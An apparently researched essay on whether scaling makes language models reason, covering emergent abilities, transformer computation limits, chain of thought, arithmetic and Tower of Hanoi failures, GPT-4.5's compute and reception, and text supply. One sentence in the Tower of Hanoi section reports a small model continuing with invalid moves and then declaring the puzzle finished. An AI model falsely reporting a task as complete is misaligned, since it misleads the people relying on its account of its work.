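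A smooth measure shows that the model is improving, but forecasting its accuracy also requires knowing how that measure will change and how it relates to accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers fell while accuracy was still near chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. They also pointed out that a lack of partial credit can't fully explain the jumps, because some occur on multiple-choice tasks.

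*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found jumps that remained when the scoring method changed. The team trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, a similar set of exams in Chinese, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren.

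Du and colleagues also scored the two sets of exams by the probability of the right option and by the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. With four options, a model can get that score without knowing any answers by always giving each option 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75). The models were learning to spread their guesses evenly instead of favouring wrong answers. Something similar could account for part of LaMDA's smooth improvement, so although discontinuous scores can create jumps, switching to a continuous score can hide a threshold.

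At a given loss, the three sizes of model performed about equally well. This helps explain why an ability doesn't appear at a fixed amount of computation. If the text and model design stay the same, any combination of model size and amount of data that brings the loss below the threshold is enough. Du and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less computation because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. Their threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokens, so it can't be compared with the losses of GPT-3 or Chinchilla. They also warn that larger models may not reveal any further thresholds.

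### Watching an ability form

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the models. They studied small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed in their random starting values. In one task, the model sees a sequence that ends in 9, then the same sequence without its last item, and must supply the 9.

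The probability that a model assigned to the right token stayed very low for thousands of training steps, then rose sharply between two saved versions. Because the answer is a single token, multiplying digit accuracies cannot explain this jump. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing also depended on the random starting values.

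The jump came when the model learned which parts of the text to attend to. Each layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. Just before the jump, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Just after it, some focused on the previous token and others on the item to copy. Baherwani and colleagues then inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from after the jump into the version of the model from before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

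In a second experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with 16 binary digits, in which each output depended on three of the inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly as the model learned which three inputs determined an output. When they built the correct attention pattern into the model, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

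Copying a sequence is far simpler than reasoning, and these models are tiny by current standards. But the result means luck may have affected the size at which addition appeared in the GPT-3 table, because OpenAI trained only one model of each size. The result also suggests that more computation can make an ability more likely without guaranteeing it at a particular size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still can't say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism.

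### Predicting a large model from small ones

If small models all score zero, their scores can't be used to predict how larger models will do. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solved this by making the test easier. They gave each model part of a worked solution, such as its first third or a copy with half the words hidden. In another version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Small models could then solve some of the problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew.

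Larger hints affected scores much as more training compute did, so the researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve to the scores, using a weighted sum of the hint level and the logarithm of the training compute. Setting the hint level to zero gives a forecast for the original test. They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, Delphi models scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

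The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K without hints. The hinted curve, fitted only to models with at most a thousandth of that model's training compute, predicted the score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the large model's compute. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics and very difficult expert questions, hints cut the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

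This undermines the idea that emergent abilities are unpredictable by nature, because here the small models contained useful information that the ordinary test could not detect. But van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts for models that already existed, and the most accurate forecast needed help from a stronger model. Every version of the method requires a correct solution to each problem, or a model that can produce one, so it can't forecast success on problems that nobody has solved. It also can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test.

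*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which scores fall at first and then recover as models grow, so a curve that can only rise would not fit either pattern.

### From a jump in scores to reasoning

A sudden rise in a score doesn't show that a model has begun to reason. MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge, so a larger model may do better because it remembers more. Reasoning could also improve gradually, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence of how the model does the task.

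*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it relies on many separate procedures that engineers built. Intelligence, on this account, means solving a wide range of problems using compact internal descriptions that leave out unimportant detail. The paper argues that language models have shown capability at best. Its standard for intelligence is demanding, though close to what general reasoning requires.

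Correct answers to addition problems can't settle whether a model reasons generally. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four newer models on simple sums. Three of them scored between 98.5% and 100% with 7 to 9 billion parameters, fewer than the GPT-3 model that got about half of its two-digit sums right. Inside the models, separate pathways handled different digit positions, even when a single token held several digits. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and found that it had not learned general rules for addition.

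GPT-3's scores suggest a similar weakness. Its three-digit results imply an accuracy of about 0.93 per digit. If it had applied one procedure to every digit with that accuracy, it would have got roughly 70% of five-digit sums right. It scored about 25% on four-digit sums and 10% on five-digit sums. Its accuracy per digit must have fallen as the numbers grew longer, whereas the method taught in schools is the same for every column.

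The jumps still matter to the dispute over scale because they make flat results harder to interpret. In 2020, it seemed that this kind of model might never learn the Word in Context task, but a larger model of the same kind later did. A score at chance level therefore doesn't prove a limit. Larger models won't necessarily improve on every such task, though, since the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were still at chance on dozens of BIG-bench tasks when Wei and colleagues wrote, many of them involving abstract reasoning. Testing reasoning requires changing the problems as well as the models, for example by making a calculation longer while keeping its rules the same.

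## Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi: what a fixed amount of work per token allows

Multiplying longer numbers takes more steps, but the rules stay the same. By the school method, two three-digit numbers require 9 single-digit products, two four-digit numbers require 16, and two 15-digit numbers require 225, plus the additions. A language model's work per token doesn't increase with the difficulty of the problem. GPT-3 sends every token through the same 96 layers, using about 350 billion FLOP, whether the next token completes 2 + 2 or a 30-digit product. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than those layers can carry out, the model can't finish it in one pass. A larger model can have more layers and so carry out more steps per pass, but the number is still limited.

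### What one pass can compute

The limit is on sequential steps rather than total arithmetic. A transformer processes all the tokens of a question at once, so a longer question gets more total computation but no more layers. Whether this matters depends on the problem. Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and someone reads out a list of swaps. Most people would follow the ball one swap at a time. A team could divide up the list, combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, but a longer list would still take more rounds.

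*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on, and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the standard conjectures of complexity theory are true, the cup game is not in TC⁰. The proof assumes the model stores numbers with limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than any real model uses.

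The limit comes from the same parallel design that makes transformers practical to train on thousands of chips. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* concludes that any model built for training on that scale will probably have a similar limit, whether or not it is a transformer. However, the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. It doesn't establish how many swaps will make a particular model fail, and a deep enough model could handle any list a person is likely to type.

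### What a chain of thought adds

A chain of thought can get past this limit, because each new token brings another pass. In the cup game, the model could write down the ball's position after every swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps. Very short notes add almost nothing. Notes about as long as the question let a transformer follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the cup game. If the notes can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. The table gives the exact results.

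| Intermediate tokens, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ | Can't play the cup game for lists of every length |
| About log n | Nothing outside L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n | Can't always tell whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| About n | All regular languages, meaning every yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer | Can play the cup game |
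| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Can find out whether a route exists, with about n² tokens |

The entries that say "can't" depend on the standard conjectures. Behind the table is a general relation between tokens and computing time. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that a transformer can solve with about t intermediate tokens. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right:

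TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the left-hand part by designing a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. It retrieves the contents of a memory cell by attending to the step where the machine last wrote there. The design needs an idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers rescale their vectors, but the upper limits hold without either.

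These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained on multiplication problems, some with the full working and the rest with only the answer. When 10% or 25% included the working, accuracy stayed close to zero throughout next-token training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. The architecture could express the method, but next-token training alone didn't make the model use it reliably.

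### Rules or remembered steps

The one-pass limit doesn't rule out multiplication, because a circuit can compute all the digit products at the same time. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that all the tasks it tested belong to a class that transformers can express. Even so, ChatGPT got only 55% of products of two three-digit numbers right and GPT-4 only 59%, and accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-4's score on products of two four-digit numbers as 4%. If GPT-4's error rate per digit product had stayed the same, going from 9 digit products to 16 would have lowered its accuracy only from 59% to about 39%.

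More training examples didn't solve the problem. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised and failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions had the same result. The team then spent $90,000 to continue both kinds of training far beyond the point where scores stopped improving, but no general method emerged. They estimated that training on every problem up to five digits by five, but none larger, would cost $12 million, or $700 million with worked solutions.

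Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching remembered pieces of calculations instead of following a rule. They drew each multiplication as a graph of small steps and counted how often each part of the graph appeared in the training data. Parts of correctly answered problems appeared much more often than equally deep parts of wrongly answered ones. The models nearly always got the earliest steps right, and many later errors came from correct operations on wrong intermediate results.

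On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were outside the training range for worked solutions, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. The model can't have got those answers by following its written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many products from its original training text. But there are 810,000 problems of this size, so it may also have done some of the calculation internally. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to the model's internal values.

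Research on newer models suggests that memorization matters less as models grow. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The small models did clearly better on products that appear in a large collection of text. Larger models' wrong answers were more often off by exactly a multiple of ten, up to 100, a typical slip in long multiplication.

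Larger models aren't reliably more accurate, though. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, had five small open models answer 16,991 multiplication problems immediately. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters got 60.8% right, and one with 2 billion got 56.4%. The larger one got 26.5% right on three-digit by three-digit problems, but its wrong answers across the whole test were off by an average of 1.1%. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. It had apparently worked out part of the answer without getting every digit right.

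### Multiplication with reasoning and with tools

By 2025, the best models could do much longer multiplications if they wrote enough tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested models on products of numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The table shows some of their results on 500 problems.

| Model | Reasoning | Exactly right | Average tokens |
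|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 14.2% | 21 |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | None | 18.2% | 22 |
| Qwen3 235B | Maximal | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 20.6% | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| GPT OSS 120B | Maximal | 87.2% | 1,820 |

The instructions forbade calculators and other tools. The reasoning the researchers could see was consistent with this, but they couldn't rule out that the closed models had used tools without showing it.

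GPT-5 went from mostly wrong to almost always right when it used about 400 times as many tokens, which fits the theory well. But extra tokens help only if the model uses them well. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than six times as many tokens as GPT OSS 120B and got fewer than half as many answers right.

This is a very inefficient way to multiply. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but a model with 50 billion active parameters would use about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 8,749 tokens. The school method needs at most 225 digit products and some additions. A calculator program gives the exact answer with very little computation, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems often use such tools for larger calculations. The model must still call the tool when it is needed and enter the right calculation.

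Some of the difficulty comes from how models represent numbers. Ordinary tokenisers split a long number into several pieces. Kreitner and colleagues instead gave each number a single token, built from the bits a computer would use to store it. A transformer with six layers and 117 million parameters then learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. By contrast, *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with 10.6 million parameters that scored zero on multi-digit multiplication. In the examples examined, it got the digit products right but usually failed on the last line, where it had to add as many as nine numbers at once. The paper attributes the failure to the model's depth, but Kreitner's result suggests that six layers can do a lot of arithmetic if the numbers are encoded in a convenient form.

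### The Illusion of Thinking

Long chains of thought may make up for the limits of a single pass. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested how long a chain can get before it breaks down, using four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
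| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The instructions gave all the rules, so the models needed no outside knowledge. A simulator checked every move, not only the final position. For two of the models, the researchers compared a version that reasoned at length with one that didn't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each version had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

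On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but both versions scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models were nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, and began to fail at seven or eight.

The reasoning models also produced fewer thinking tokens when the puzzles became too hard. The number rose with puzzle size at first, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

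Two other results are harder to explain by length alone. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a complete procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and another for Checker Jumping, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without them. Success also varied greatly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong by the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models had therefore seen few examples.

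### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to complete. The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with 10 disks and 32,767 with 15. A budget of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move for 15 disks, which is too few because each move consists of three numbers and punctuation. The instructions also required the models to write out the full list of moves while thinking and again in the answer. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

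Apple's revised paper leaves out Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The main finding remains, because the collapse starts on smaller puzzles. Eight disks need only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. River Crossing scores mostly collapsed at three pairs. To check whether random choices between tokens caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with random choices it had solved 18.2% of them and failed at nine disks.

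A low error rate per move could account for much of this sudden drop. If R1 got each move right independently 99.3% of the time, it would solve about 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 18% of eight-disk puzzles and 3% of nine-disk puzzles, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With a 3% success rate, 25 attempts would often produce no solutions. But a constant error rate can't fully explain the results. At that rate, the first mistake in a failed eight-disk attempt would come at around move 90 on average, later than the models' typical first mistake. It also doesn't explain why the models reduced their effort.

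*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule: the smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each turn in between has only one legal move. The fixed amount of work in a single pass is enough for each move. In a preliminary test, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens.

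Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled a correct program. That is a fair objection for a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi. Still, the program shows that the models had the method available in some form, and the long lists of moves show that they couldn't carry it out reliably when they had to write out each move. Neither test shows whether a model could invent a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, which matters more for general reasoning.

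Models often fail by losing track of the disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows Qwen3-4B, a small model working without extended reasoning, attempting a seven-disk puzzle of 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put a large disk on top of a smaller one. The model continued with invalid moves and, at move 63, output a statement that the puzzle was finished.

### How success falls with length

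Dziri and colleagues had predicted that errors would build up in this way. If each step fails with probability ε and the model never recovers, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. Their formula also includes a chance c, at each step, of recovering from an earlier mistake. For very long calculations, the success rate can then be as high as c / (c + ε), so a model that makes a mistake once in a thousand steps but has a one-in-ten chance of recovering could still succeed 99% of the time. A model that checks its work well enough can therefore avoid the exponential decline.

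*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training models smaller than R1 to imitate it. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and picking an item from a list. Each task had 100 problems at each of 12 sizes, from 2 items to 500, and the models could write up to 75,000 tokens.

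The results fitted this formula well:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−n/ν)

Here p(n) is the chance of solving a problem with n items, p₀ is the starting level and p∞ is the level reached on very long problems, which can be 50% for a yes-or-no question. ν measures how slowly success declines, and it rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. If success starts near 100% and falls towards zero, these values correspond to error rates of about 3.8% per item for the smallest model and 0.3% for the largest.

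Larger models therefore handled longer problems, but with diminishing returns. On the addition task, ν grew as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters made ν about 1.6 times as large. Exponents for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1. Larger models did more computation per token but didn't generally use fewer tokens for correct answers.

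Laber and colleagues present this as a warning against relying on size alone, but these returns diminish much more slowly than those in Kaplan's scaling laws for the loss. With an exponent of 0.69, a model needs only 2.7 times as many parameters to handle lists twice as long equally well.

Patil and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. They asked seven models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters to add up many single-digit products, such as 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4. Every model was perfect up to 12 products, but accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30. Patil and colleagues called this a hard architectural constraint. The theory of chains of thought makes such a constraint unlikely, because a model can keep a running total. By Laber's formula, the 70-billion-parameter model would get roughly nine in ten sums of 30 numbers right. The models tested were older ones without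 reasoning training, so the collapse probably reflects how they worked through the sums rather than what the architecture allows.

### From small models to frontier systems

Large commercial models are also weak at long multiplication in a single pass. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got fewer long products right than Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did with little or no reasoning. Nothing in the theory suggests that larger models will lose this weakness, and developers have less reason to fix it when a model can reason at length or call a calculator.

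The finding about tokens is harder to generalize. Laber and colleagues compared models that all learned from R1's answers, so the models may have copied the length of those answers along with the methods. Laber and colleagues also point out that current training usually rewards correctness but not brevity. In Kreitner's tests, GPT OSS 120B used less than a third as many tokens as Qwen3 235B and got more products right, despite being about half the size. Training can evidently make a model use fewer tokens, even if size alone does not.

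The exact point of collapse also depends on the models tested. The Apple team used systems from early 2025, and Laber's largest is a distilled model with a tenth of R1's parameters. Any system that makes independent mistakes and doesn't correct them will still accumulate errors, but the length at which this matters depends on its error rate, whether it checks its work and whether it can use tools. Extending Laber's fit far beyond its data suggests that a model would need about 40 trillion parameters to have a ν of 30,000 in addition, although a one-line program can add 30,000 numbers exactly.

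Bolton and colleagues point out that language models have produced research-level proofs while remaining unreliable at arithmetic. Repeating a known procedure many times without error is therefore a separate skill from finding an argument, so a model's collapse on long procedures is weak evidence of a limit on its ability to find arguments.

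## GPT-4.5: what a much larger pretraining run bought

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and answered without first writing a chain of thought, which makes it the best-known test of whether a bigger pretraining run still improves reasoning without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-4o, on every test in OpenAI's announcement, but many people found it disappointing, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within five months.

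### How much larger was it?

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count or training compute. In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), it mentioned more compute, more data and a better architecture, and added: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* took this as a hint that the model had used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o.

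Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training computation start from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI, relying partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, estimates that the final run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. For GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports of about 25,000 A100 chips running for about 100 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and an A100 about 0.3 × 10^15. If both runs achieved the same fraction of peak speed, GPT-4.5 used 5 to 22 times as much computation as GPT-4. If that fraction was one third, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 between 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26.

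Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which it labels as low-precision. It estimated the compute for at least one other model on the same list from benchmark scores. If it did the same for GPT-4.5, the figure can't be used to judge whether the scores were worth the compute. The estimate based on chips avoids this problem, and a tenfold increase over GPT-4 is near the middle of its range.

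OpenAI also had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough computing power, according to the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

### Scores, price and withdrawal

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
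| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The largest gain over GPT-4o was in mathematics, where the score nearly quadrupled. OpenAI's human testers also preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's, but only in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question.

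GPT-4.5 knew far more than o3-mini but was much worse at competition mathematics. On two programming tests, o3-mini won one easily and lost the other badly. More embarrassingly for OpenAI, The Decoder noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in many areas despite being significantly smaller. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an even older Claude model. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

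The price made these comparisons look worse. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Lockwood lists GPT-4o at $5 and $15, so GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much for input and ten times as much for output. OpenAI called it "very large and compute-intensive" and warned at the launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. In April 2025 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the developer service that July, and recommended GPT-4.1, a much cheaper model with similar or better results on many tasks. The withdrawal shows that GPT-4.5 was a poor product at that price, but it is weaker evidence about whether the extra pretraining had worked.

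The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model proof that the company could continue the scaling paradigm. Lockwood drew the opposite conclusion, calling it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. OpenAI was also inconsistent about how advanced the model was. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reports that an OpenAI white paper denied it was a "frontier model", while the launch statement placed it at the frontier of unsupervised learning, OpenAI's term for pretraining.

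### Did the scaling law predict this?

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, GPT-4.5 probably improved about as much as the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts. By that formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.18, where C is the computation, so 5 to 22 times the computation should reduce it by 25% to 43%. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's loss, so outsiders can only compare this prediction with test scores. GPT-4.5 got 39% fewer factual questions, 38% fewer science questions and 30% fewer mathematics problems wrong than GPT-4o. On the software faults, it failed only about 11% less often.

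These numbers are about the right size, but they can't confirm the formula, because no law connects loss to scores on such tests. GPT-4o is also the wrong baseline, because it came out more than a year after GPT-4 and had already benefited from better methods. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, accounts for such improvements by assuming that they make each unit of computation four times as effective every year. Over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, that would multiply the effect of the extra chips by 16. GPT-4o would already have had a good part of this benefit, so GPT-4.5's lead over it should be much smaller than its lead over GPT-4. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* likewise argues that GPT-4.5 is very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 and looks weak only compared with more recent models.

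Much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from what people expected of it. Earlier full steps in OpenAI's numbering, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, had each increased computation about a hundredfold. GPT-4.5 was half a step, and people compared it with models released since GPT-4.

### Did the tests favour reasoning training?

On competition mathematics, o3-mini clearly did better than GPT-4.5 because it had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and GPT-4.5 did not. But this difference in training can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also answer without extended reasoning, and GPT-4.5's gain on software faults was small.

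When it launched GPT-4.5, OpenAI predicted that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning. The obvious test was to give GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as o3-mini, but OpenAI never released such a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* suggests a reason. Reinforcement learning was giving large gains on smaller models, and scaling it up to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute than OpenAI could spare with competitors close behind.

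### Was good text running short?

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 10 trillion words. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of GPT-4.5's estimated size would need 18 to 40 trillion tokens, which raises the question of whether that much text exists.

The best-known estimate, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives the same dates, and Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* discusses the Index under the heading of "peak data".

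With 300 trillion tokens of text and 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND rule puts the largest possible run at about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, more than 50 times the high estimate for GPT-4.5. With only 100 trillion tokens, the limit would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP, still at least six times GPT-4.5's compute. The amount of available text therefore didn't limit GPT-4.5. It could limit pretraining after one or two more tenfold increases in compute, and sooner if companies keep training smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

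Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as new text would have. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

The effect of training on synthetic data, meaning text written by models, depends on how developers use it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and the text eventually degenerated into nonsense. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the models stayed stable if the original human text remained in the training data. Few developers would throw that text away, so the first experiment shows what could go wrong more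 than what is likely to happen. Text from a stronger model can also be very useful, as it was for the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

The quality of GPT-4.5's training data may have mattered more than the quantity. The model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, 16 months before its release, and The Decoder suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had benefited from advances in synthetic data since then. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data from smaller models, but mentioned this only in connection with following users' intentions and conversing naturally.

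### The case that scaling has stalled

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research after that. He said these dates were accurate to within a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). His main reason is that he thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Kellogg, *Bluesky Thread*, 2025), which has little to do with a shortage of chips or text. A bright 15-year-old knows very little compared with GPT-4.5 but can learn a new job by doing it, and Sutskever thinks pretraining has no equivalent of this. The Decoder reported that he later clarified that he expects scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing.

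Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little information about the world. In a March 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that a large model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He compared this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours and whose optic nerves, at 20 megabytes per second, have carried about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much. He therefore wants systems that learn from video by predicting abstract features of what will happen rather than individual pixels.

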